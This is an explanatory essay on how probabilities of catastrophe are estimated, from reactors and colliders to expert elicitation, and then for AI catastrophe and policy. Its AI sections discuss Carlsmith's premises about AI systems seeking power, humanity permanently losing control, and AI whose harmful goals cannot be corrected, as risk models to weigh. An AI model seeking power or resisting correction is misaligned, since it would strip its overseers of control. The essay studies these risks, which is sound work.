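
Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. Then:

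P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The reader should put the risk at about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility of a flaw, so making the original calculation more exact would hardly help.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in a scientific argument is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. The strangelet argument by Dar and colleagues had about 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. Experts have made serious mistakes even when the stakes were high. In 1954, American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb to explode with the force of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. The explosion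 was equivalent to 15 million tons because they had neglected reactions involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

The collider arguments also had a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when RHIC had already been running for five years. People can only ever observe that their own planet has survived, however dangerous the universe is, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

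That case shows that experts can miss a flaw in an important safety argument, but also that a flaw need not mean danger. The hardest number to choose is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues used 1 in 1,000 for illustration and admitted that people have very little idea what it should be. A physicist might answer that a mistake in a paper about strangelets doesn't make strangelets any more likely to exist, and choose one in a billion, which would keep the total at about one in a billion. The formula's result therefore depends on a probability that readers have to judge for themselves.

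The same arithmetic applies to reactors. Suppose there was a 10% chance in 1975 that Rasmussen's team had left out something important, and that in that case reactors melt down once in 1,000 years:

P(X) = 0.9 × (1/17,000) + 0.1 × (1/1,000) ≈ 0.00015

This is about 1 in 6,500, or 2.6 times the team's figure. The correction is far smaller than in the first example because the team had not claimed the risk was tiny.

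Scientists can reduce the effect of a possible flaw in one argument by giving several independent ones. Physicists did this when they assessed the danger of microscopic black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. Theory implies that the black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would long ago have produced charged ones that got stuck in the Earth, which has survived. If they also lost their charge, any that could consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a million. The arguments share some physics, so the actual benefit is smaller.

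### Testing the experts first

When there are too few data for a fault tree and no theory good enough to give a limit, researchers ask specialists for their judgement through a structured procedure called expert elicitation. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a version that tests the experts before relying on them.

Each expert answers a set of test questions from their own field. The organisers know the answers or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value, so that they think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low one and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. About one true answer in ten should therefore fall outside a well-calibrated expert's ranges. Cooke then calculates:

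weight = calibration score × information score

An expert's calibration score is the probability that someone whose ranges were right would do at least as badly by chance. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. Experts with very poor calibration can get no weight.

Suppose Clara and David each answer ten test questions. One true answer falls outside Clara's ranges, four fall between her low and middle values, and five fall between her middle and high values, which gives her a calibration score of about 0.68. David gives much narrower ranges, and six true answers fall outside them, three below and three above, so his score is about 0.002. Even if David's information score is three times Clara's, Cooke's formula, which ignores how famous each scientist is, gives Clara about 99% of the weight.

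Cooke's method gives organisers a reason to trust one expert over another only if people who do well on the test questions also do well on the real question. Abigail Colson and Cooke checked part of this in 2017 by using some of the test questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to grade the combined answers. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies on a measure combining calibration and information, but equal weights did better on calibration alone. The grading questions all had known answers, so the check did not cover forecasts of rare disasters.

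In a well-known use of the method, Jonathan Bamber, Cooke and colleagues asked 22 specialists how much melting ice from Greenland and Antarctica would raise the sea by 2100, and published the results in 2019. For 5°C of warming, the specialists' combined median estimate was 51 centimetres, with a 5% chance of more than 178. For 2°C, the figures were 26 and 81 centimetres. Computer models struggle to simulate how quickly large ice sheets might collapse. The specialists' upper figures gave coastal planners estimates that the models couldn't reliably supply, though nobody can check them against the actual rise until 2100.

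In the mid-1990s, the US Department of Energy asked ten earth scientists to estimate the chance that molten rock would break into the tunnels it planned to dig for nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The scientists visited the site, heard rival theories, and each built their own model from the ages and positions of nearby volcanoes, the youngest of which was under 100,000 years old. The organisers gave all ten equal weight instead of using test questions. The average estimate was about 1.5 in 100 million a year, and the published range ran from about 0.05 to 5 in 100 million.

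Under the rules for the site, the department could ignore events with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in 10,000 years, or 1 in 100 million a year. The average was slightly above that limit, so the department had to work out what an eruption would do. A second panel, which finished in 2008, arrived at roughly twice the first panel's figure. A change of that size doesn't discredit the first estimate, because the range covered a factor of about 90.

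### Words with numbers attached

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its authors a scale of hedges with fixed numerical meanings:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

IPCC reports state confidence in a finding separately from its probability, on a five-step scale from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. Readers can therefore tell a low probability that rests on strong evidence from one that rests on little. David Budescu's experiments showed that ordinary readers often misjudge the probability terms, but specialists and officials can look up the definitions.

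The IPCC's guidance lets authors leave out a probability when the evidence won't support one. They did this in 2021 for the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries heat towards northern Europe. In 2019 the IPCC had called a collapse before 2100 "very unlikely" (0–10%), with medium confidence, which is a judgment of how good the evidence is. In 2021 it dropped the range and said only that it had medium confidence that no abrupt collapse would happen by then.

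The 2021 report treats sea level similarly. It says that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 "cannot be ruled out" if emissions are very high, and gives this low confidence, drawing partly on Bamber's elicitation. The phrase comes with a height, a date, an emissions scenario and a confidence level, though it is the sort of hedge that people who favour numbers complain about.

Some of the physics behind these reports has a good record. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 model projections of global temperature made between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched what happened, and 14 did after the team allowed for differences between the assumed and actual levels of emissions and other influences on the climate. This supports the IPCC's projections of gradual warming more than its judgements about sudden collapses, which have no such record.

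### Why people accepted some numbers and not others

Physicists building the first atomic bomb considered whether it might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the work if the chance had been above three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower. Adrian Kent looked for the source of this figure. The physicists' technical report argued convincingly against such a fire but contained no probability and no basis for calculating one. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head".

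Nobody could check Compton's number because it was not broken down into parts. Rasmussen's estimate combined thousands of them, so Lewis and colleagues could accept the fault trees and reject the margins of error. Adrian Kent could accept the astronomers' count of supernovae and dispute what the physicists concluded from it. In both cases, people who had not produced the estimate found mistakes its authors had missed, and the authors or their sponsors publicly retreated. The *Black Hole Case* (2009), another legal paper, notes that Brookhaven's review panel included Frank Wilczek, whose published comments had helped start the strangelet scare. Kent thought that experts with no stake in an experiment should take part in such reviews, and that people should agree on an acceptable risk before anyone calculates the actual one.

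Different kinds of support also protect against different mistakes. Data on pumps can't reveal an accident that nobody thought to include in the tree. A theory can set a limit far below anything people could observe, but the limit holds only if the theory is right. Test questions can show that a volcanologist is overconfident, but not that anyone knows when a volcano will erupt. Published ranges help only if they are wide enough, and Rasmussen's were too narrow.

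Acceptance is a poor guide to accuracy. NASA's managers believed the figure of 1 in 100,000 until Challenger, while the NRC disowned an estimate that was probably much closer to the truth than the figure of 1 in a million that it replaced. The NRC did keep the part of Rasmussen's work that depended least on the exact figures. If every accident in a fault tree is five times as likely as the engineers think, their total is badly wrong, but they have still ranked the accidents correctly, so they know which valve to fix first.

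## Can those methods produce a probability for AI catastrophe?

Several researchers have tried to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe by combining smaller estimates, much as Rasmussen's team calculated a meltdown rate from the failure rates of pumps and valves. In the best-known attempt, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (April 2021), Carlsmith broke one kind of catastrophe into six premises, gave a credence for each and multiplied the credences.

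Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote about AI systems that can make plans, understand what they would gain from power over people, and beat the best humans at work such as science, strategy or persuasion. Each credence in the table is conditional on the premises above it being true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Credence |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
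| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

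The total is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

None of the six figures came from a record of failures. Carlsmith based the 65% on his own forecast of AI progress, informed by his employer's research and expert opinion, and said he hadn't thought much about the 95%.

Small changes to the premises' probabilities have a large effect on the overall estimate. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises it from 5% to 12%, and subtracting ten from each lowers it to 1.8%. Few people could say whether their credence in such a premise is 40% or 50%. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high figures, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also admitted that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, without new figures for the separate premises.

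Other researchers can at least examine the premises one at a time. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for example, matches its own claims to Carlsmith's.

### Linked steps and missing routes

Multiplying the credences is correct only if each one takes the earlier premises as given. Carlsmith warns that people find it hard to imagine those premises being true, so they may treat the premises as less connected than they are.

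Suppose a disaster happens only if two safeguards fail. There is a 50% chance that the developers are careless, in which case each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing. If they are careful, each has a 10% chance. Taken alone, each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, so someone who treats them as independent puts the risk of disaster at 25%. The correct figure is much higher:

0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 41%

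This is the same mistake as ignoring a maintenance error that disables both of a reactor's pumps. But links between steps can also lower the risk. A trillion-dollar disaster might frighten governments into acting, which would make a complete loss of human power less likely. Overlooking that would make the total too high.

Leaving out routes to catastrophe makes the total too low. Carlsmith noted that someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. He thought such cases might add a percentage point or two. He left out other routes entirely, such as people using AI to seize power for themselves. Even if all six credences are right, 5% is only a lower bound for AI catastrophe in general. But he also had two reasons to suspect that his estimate was too high. Detailed stories about the future usually turn out wrong, and most of the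 people he discussed AI risk with were already worried about it.

The number of premises can also affect the result. A person who never goes above 90% for any premise can't get an overall probability above 53% with six premises, or above 12% with twenty. Using very few premises can make the estimate too high, because one premise can hide several things that all have to go wrong. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement is weak evidence, because he chose both sets of numbers and tried to keep them consistent.

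Two economists include a second route in their model. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use four probabilities: that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives (p₁), that it takes over the main decisions if so (p₂), that its goals then conflict with human flourishing (p₃), and that an AI with good goals at first can't be corrected when they later prove harmful (p₄). Then:

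p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, the formula gives about 19%. Growiec and Prettner list this as an illustration of Yoshua Bengio's 20%. For other well-known people, they likewise choose inputs that roughly reproduce each person's published figure. The formula therefore can't support any of those figures. Growiec and Prettner call the inputs "rough numerical guesses", say that to their knowledge nobody has asked experts for the four probabilities, and decline to make a forecast.

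The 19% figure is also not a neutral answer for someone who knows nothing, because, like Scott Alexander's 50%, it depends on how the possibilities are divided. With only two steps, one for the arrival of AI and one for everything afterwards, assigning 50% to each would give 25%.

### Which parts can anyone measure?

Reactor engineers could look up how often a pump fails. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain why nobody can look up similar failure rates for a modern AI system. Engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing an AI system's risks to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

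They therefore recommend broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. This avoids false precision, but the range widens as the probabilities are multiplied. If a catastrophe requires three steps, each with a probability between 10% and 100%, its overall probability could be anything from 0.1% to 100%.

Researchers have got closer to measurement with cyberattacks, which happen often. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, using the formula:

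yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI raises all four factors by half, it rises to about $253 million, roughly five times as much.

To model attacks without AI, the team used threat reports and past cases, and an expert checked each model. They represented AI's abilities by its scores on two sets of hacking tasks. But no data showed how a score would change the number of attackers or the damage they do. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated this for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the other scenarios, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts.

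On the ransomware scenario, the AI's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If all three quantities in the formula were 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. AI increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios, but Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

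In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) intend the same approach to cover loss of control over AI, but they have tested it mainly on cyberattacks. They say there is too little data on harm from AI to check such models properly. Still, people could eventually check a forecast about cybercrime. If a model predicted ten times as much damage and the yearly totals didn't change, they would know something was wrong.

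Even that check is getting harder. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts, where participants noted that sources differ widely on how much damage attacks cause and that records of attacks often don't show whether AI helped. As attackers use AI more routinely, researchers will also find it harder to tell what attacks would have looked like without it. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be linked, but Jackson and colleagues note that most current models treat their inputs as independent, usually without justification.

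Insurers face a similar shortage of past cases when they price terrorism risk. Carpenter (2026) points out in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. An estimate of what a disaster would cost would still not establish how likely it is.

### Asking AI models for the number

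In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute used AI models to estimate the risk. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard that began with four leading models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that each model searches the web, reads what it finds, and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The process runs every week, and the dashboard shows the median.

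A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. On 10 September the medians were:

| Period | Catastrophe caused by AI | Catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

The models' median of 6% is three times the 2% that the institute's expert panel gave for 2050. The four models ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two, so three of the models must have given at least 4.5%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent forecasters, because only two companies made the models, and the models probably learned from much of the same text.

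AIRO also covers smaller harms from epidemics, cyberattacks and AI systems acting against their developers' intentions. The models forecast whether the harm will pass a series of thresholds, either through deaths or through an equivalent amount of illness or economic damage. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in economic damage. A cyberattack that killed nobody could pass it, so these are not forecasts of deaths alone.

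The estimates depend heavily on the threshold for catastrophe. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Either "catastrophic" covers much smaller harms in that study than in AIRO, or the experts' estimates differ enormously from the AI models'.

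The institute also asks how the risk depends on AI progress, which it measures with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of many AI tests. In September the models' median forecast for the top score in March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a higher score, one it had given a one in four chance of being exceeded, the forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. That would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%.

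One reason to be careful with the 1.42 is that AI models may be poor at conditional forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier the institute had found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary forecasts. Experts told him that models had probably improved since but were still behind the best superforecasters.

A conditional forecast also doesn't show what causes what. A race between companies could make AI both more capable and more dangerous, so we can't tell from the factor of 1.42 how much safer slower progress would be. Researchers at the institute are studying the difference between correlation and causation with the strategy game Freeciv, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it out again.

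### How far does the models' skill extend?

AI models are now very good at ordinary forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute tests them with ForecastBench, which uses questions generated from data such as share prices, along with questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute reported that a system from Cassi AI had become the first to rank above the median superforecaster on the questions from markets and forecasting sites.

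Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had answered in July 2024 and had worked mostly alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the institute acknowledges that its human baseline is old. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, found that nobody had tested claims of parity rigorously enough to rule out luck or leakage, where a model has access to information from after the date of its forecast.

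Leakage isn't a problem in live tournaments, where nobody knows the answers yet, and AI does well in those too. Robert de Neufville wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI systems held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup, including first. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He thinks AI's main advantage is that it can do a week's research in half an hour. One system, for example, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He also says AI can base almost every part of a forecast on how often similar things have happened. That advantage is much smaller for a catastrophe with no precedent.

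Models may also lean on estimates that people have already published. ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price for each market question. In a reanalysis, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, and that none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of comparisons. The institute also ran its own baseline models with and without the price:

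| Forecasts on market questions | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50 |
| Baseline models without the price | 51.5 |
| Baseline models with the price | 68.1 |
| Submitting the price unchanged | 70.9 |

Those models therefore did barely better than a coin toss when they had no human estimate to start from. Cassi's system did much better and came closer than any other AI entry to beating the market.

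AIRO's models can find Hinton's 10–20%, the tournament medians and the institute's own panel results on the web. Their figures are higher than the panel's, so they haven't simply copied it, but they may have blended several published estimates. Blending could be sensible, and Hinton also adjusts his figure towards other people's, but it would mean that AIRO's figures aren't independent evidence about the risk. The institute could test for this by running the same models with published risk estimates blocked from their searches, though the models would still have seen many of them in training.

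AIRO's models may also underestimate AI progress, as other forecasters have. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and AI solved one in September. If the models do underestimate progress, their estimate for 2030 is probably too low, since they rate faster progress as more dangerous.

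Suppose there is a 5% chance that the models have badly misjudged the next few years, and that the risk by 2030 is 10% if they have. Using the formula from Ord and colleagues:

0.95 × 0.47% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.95%

That is twice AIRO's figure, and more than half of it comes from two numbers that nobody can look up.

### What other sciences had

The methods that worked for reactors, colliders and asteroids each relied on something that researchers mostly lack for an AI catastrophe, though they have more of it for cyberattacks.

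| What researchers had | AI-assisted cyberattacks | AI killing a tenth of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rates for separate steps (reactors) | Partly, from past attacks | No |
| A well-tested theory that limits the risk (colliders) | No | No |
| Smaller events that follow the same pattern (asteroids) | Yes | Unclear |
| Experts tested on questions from their own field (ice sheets) | Possible | Only on nearer questions about AI |
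| Separate parts that outsiders can dispute (reactors, colliders) | Yes | Yes, for Carlsmith's premises |

AIRO's forecasts of smaller incidents are the best hope for improvement, because people will be able to score them. However, an AI system able to overpower humanity might behave very differently from one that hacks a company during a test, whereas a 20-metre asteroid and a 10-kilometre one obey the same physics.

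Better test questions would help too. To find the questions whose answers would be most informative, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, asked experts to draw simple networks of forecasting questions about AI risk.

About four years have passed since the release of ChatGPT without an AI catastrophe, which barely limits how high the annual probability of one could be. If the chance had been 53% every year, humanity would have had a 5% chance of getting this far (0.47⁴), so four safe years rule out little below that. They are even weaker evidence about the risk from more capable systems.

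Like Rasmussen's fault trees, the cyberattack models might prove more useful for ranking dangers than for their totals. Murray and colleagues' results suggest that AI helps attackers most with getting into a system, running malicious code and doing damage once inside, though the effects vary a lot within each stage. Carlsmith's calculation can't rank its premises this way, because halving any one of the six credences halves the total. Anyone deciding where to work would also need to know which one is easiest to lower.

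## Should governments act on these probabilities?

If a researcher chooses where to work based on a rough guess and the guess is wrong, the consequences fall mostly on her, but a government that restricts AI imposes them on other people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor therefore think officials need a better reason than a forecaster's credence, and they want governments to leave estimates of extinction risk out of policy altogether. Their critics answer that officials can't avoid judging how likely the danger is, even if they never state a number.

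### Reasons the public can examine

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that someone who publishes odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, because people are free to ignore the odds, as they aren't with a law. They hold that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who restricts AI because a forecaster put the risk at 10% must be able to explain that number to the public, and only the forecaster can supply the explanation.

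Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and run. The people who benefit from these models would have to give them up because of a future danger that many don't believe in. Narayanan and Kapoor are less concerned about private companies using risk forecasts, or about governments using forecasts of AI's progress to prepare for economic disruption.

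Narayanan and Kapoor return to this question in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they discuss the 2024 fight over California's AI safety bill. Some opponents were companies protecting their interests. But from their own experience, Narayanan and Kapoor have the impression that many of the scholars who opposed the bill thought the government was exceeding its authority, because the reasons given for the bill convinced only people who already shared its assumptions.

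The argument is strong against a bare number but weaker against one published with reasons. Joseph Carlsmith published six premises with his reasons for each, so citizens can at least see what they are rejecting. Reasonable people reject some of those premises, which would be enough to rule out acting on them under a strict reading of the principle, but that reading would also rule out a lot of ordinary policy. For example, governments decide which nuclear reactors may run even though reasonable people disagree about the dangers of nuclear power.

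A government can also fail this test without using anyone's p(doom). *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, reports that the White House announced a framework in August 2026 for evaluating the capabilities of the most advanced models but chose not to publish it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). If officials restrict a model under that framework, outsiders can't check their reasons.

### Pascal's wager

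Narayanan and Kapoor think multiplying probabilities by stakes is badly misleading when the probability is a guess and the possible loss is almost unlimited. Some people count extinction as the loss of everyone who might ever have lived, so for them even a minute risk outweighs every other concern. Blaise Pascal similarly argued that people should believe in God because any chance of eternity in hell outweighs what they give up by believing.

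Enormous stakes can also appear on both sides of the calculation. Suppose the future could contain 10¹⁶ lives, and a pause in AI development lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion, which saves ten million lives in expectation. If the pause also raises the chance by two in a billion, perhaps by giving a less careful developer time to catch up, the net effect is an expected loss of ten million lives. Nobody can tell one in a billion from two in a billion, so the calculation can't show whether a pause would help.

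Readers of AI Snake Oil, as Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter was then called, replied that most people who fear AI don't think the chance is tiny. One noted that "extremely unlikely" could mean 2% or 0.0001%, and that the difference matters because people prepare for a house fire at 2% but ignore a vengeful god at 0.0001%. Another observed that nobody would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of a critical part breaking in a nuclear plant. The comparison to Pascal's wager is a good objection to anyone who thinks any non-zero chance is enough to justify action. It is a weak objection to someone who has reasons for saying 5%, although Narayanan and Kapoor would still call the 5% a guess.

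### Can officials avoid judging the odds?

An employee of Metaculus, writing in a personal capacity, answered that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on estimates of their own. The employee asked how much restricting AI would increase existential risk, and what range the pair mean when they recommend policies that suit "a range of possible estimates". A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter similarly argued that preparing for one future often makes another worse, so an official who sets priorities is judging likelihood, however uncertain she says she is.

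The employee also described how a public number helped people follow a growing danger. In December 2021, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. The figure rose to 45% by 28 January, around the time President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and reached 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. But the forecasters could watch troops gathering, and they learned the outcome within weeks. A rising p(doom) may reflect similar evidence or only a change of mood.

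Another of the employee's examples unintentionally supports the case for numbers. One person puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. After an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day, the first raises her estimate to one in a thousand and the second to 10.2%. The first person had given the attack a 1% chance. Since 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, her original estimate should have been at least ten times higher. If she had said only that the risk was tiny and that an attack would worry her, nobody could have found the mistake.

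Uncertainty does not favour doing nothing either. One reader imagined reliable news that aliens would reach the Earth in twenty years, with no information about what they wanted. Governments would still prepare, even with no reference class and no theory. The comparison somewhat overstates the case for action, because the aliens' arrival is certain, whereas people still disagree about when or whether superintelligence will come.

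### How likely does the danger have to be?

An official can often make a decision without knowing the probability, as long as she knows which side of some threshold it falls on. Suppose a measure costs C and removes a share s of a risk, and the catastrophe would cause a loss L. If the catastrophe has probability p without the measure, the measure prevents an expected loss of p × s × L. It is worth its cost when:

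p > C / (sL)

Take a catastrophe that kills 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity, and value each life at $1 million, well below the figure American agencies use. L is then $800 trillion. The costs and effects in this table are invented:

| Measure | Cost (C) | Share of risk removed (s) | Worthwhile if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and inspections | $4 billion | 1% | 0.05% |
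| A one-year pause in frontier development | $4 trillion | 10% | 5% |
| A ban lasting decades | $200 trillion | 80% | 31% |

Median estimates for a catastrophe of this size by 2100 range from about 2%, for the superforecasters of 2022, to about 12%, for that year's AI experts and for the AI models in the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard. Anyone whose estimate falls within that range should support incident reporting and oppose the ban, and more precise forecasts would change neither decision. The pause is worthwhile at 12% but not at 2%, so the decision on it depends on which forecasters are right. Someone who accepted the 0.01% that lists attribute to Yann LeCun would reject all three measures.

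Narayanan and Kapoor worry that even a 1% risk of catastrophe would seem to justify stopping AI development. A large possible loss does make cheap precautions look worthwhile, but not every precaution. On these figures, a pause at 1% risk would prevent an expected loss of $0.8 trillion and cost five times that, so it wouldn't be justified.

The answer is just as sensitive to s as to p. If a pause removes only 2% of the risk, the threshold rises from 5% to 25%. Much of the dispute is about s. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that keeping powerful AI in few hands leaves everyone dependent on the same models, with the same weaknesses, and shuts most researchers out of safety work. If they are right that restrictions increase the risk, s is negative. A pause is then a mistake at any probability, and a worse one the higher p(doom) is. So two officials who both say 10% could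 disagree about whether to pause.

The formula also needs the probability of catastrophe without the measure, which isn't what most people report. Paul Christiano, for example, gave 15% for a takeover by human-built AI, but about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it. An official who used the 15% to decide whether to act would already be counting the benefit of acting. Forecasters can avoid this problem by estimating the risk under two named policies and comparing them. This also answers a reader of AI Snake Oil who thought the whole approach was useless because companies make AI controllable partly in order to sell it, so nobody can say what a world without precautions would look like. For the pause to be worth $4 trillion, it would have to lower the risk by half a percentage point, for example from 5% to 4.5%, and it is doubtful that anyone can forecast a difference that small.

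Some policy researchers already work backwards this way. A 2025 report listed on RAND's *September 11 2001 Terrorist Attacks* page sets out what would have to be true for different measures against AI risks to justify their costs.

### Who has to prove their case?

Narayanan and Kapoor list several reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk and none why they might underestimate it. They explain in a footnote that the burden of evidence is "asymmetric", and that high estimates need the closest scrutiny because campaigners use them to argue for restrictions on freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor would want the same scrutiny applied to low estimates if people used those to argue for restrictions.

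On this view, leaving companies alone is the neutral choice. Someone who thinks advanced AI might kill her could reply that the company is imposing a risk on her without her consent, so the company should have to prove its case. Governments sometimes do put the burden of proof on companies. A drug company, for example, has to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it.

The two later gave a more graded answer in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedures. They argue that an intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification, but accept that precaution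 is sometimes warranted.

The threshold calculation can include a graded burden but not an absolute one. An official who thinks restrictions on liberty are bad in themselves can increase C to reflect that. If she doubles C for the pause, its threshold rises from 5% to 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can put a number on how bad such restrictions are, and they may be right, but officials weigh liberty against safety whenever they set a speed limit.

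### Choosing without a single number

Precaution is the oldest alternative. In its mild form, precaution means that officials shouldn't use a lack of scientific certainty as an excuse not to act. Project Syndicate's *A Precautionary Approach to Artificial Intelligence* applies this to AI, arguing that policymakers can't wait for scientists to learn more when facts are uncertain, stakes are high and decisions are urgent. The strong form of precaution forbids an activity until someone proves it safe. It contradicts itself when delay is dangerous too, for instance if people would die of diseases that AI could have helped treat.

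Several AI companies have already taken precautions without first settling how likely an attack with biological weapons was. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that they added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

Robust decision making takes a different approach. Analysts compare policies across many possible futures and look for one that does tolerably well in nearly all of them. A small example, with invented losses, shows how it works:

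| Policy | Loss if AI is easy to control | Loss if AI is hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Prepare for accidents and attacks | 2 | 60 |
| Pause development | 20 | 50 |

One common method compares policies by their regret, the gap between a policy's loss and the smallest loss possible in the same future. Doing nothing has a regret of 50 if AI is hard to control, and pausing has a regret of 20 if it is easy to control. Preparing never has a regret above 10, so a cautious official would choose it without assigning any probabilities.

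But the choice still implies a view of the odds, as the critics say. Someone who minimised her expected loss would prepare only if she put the chance that AI is hard to control between about 5% and 64%. Below that range she would do nothing, and above it she would pause. Narayanan and Kapoor are also right that the implied view can be very rough.

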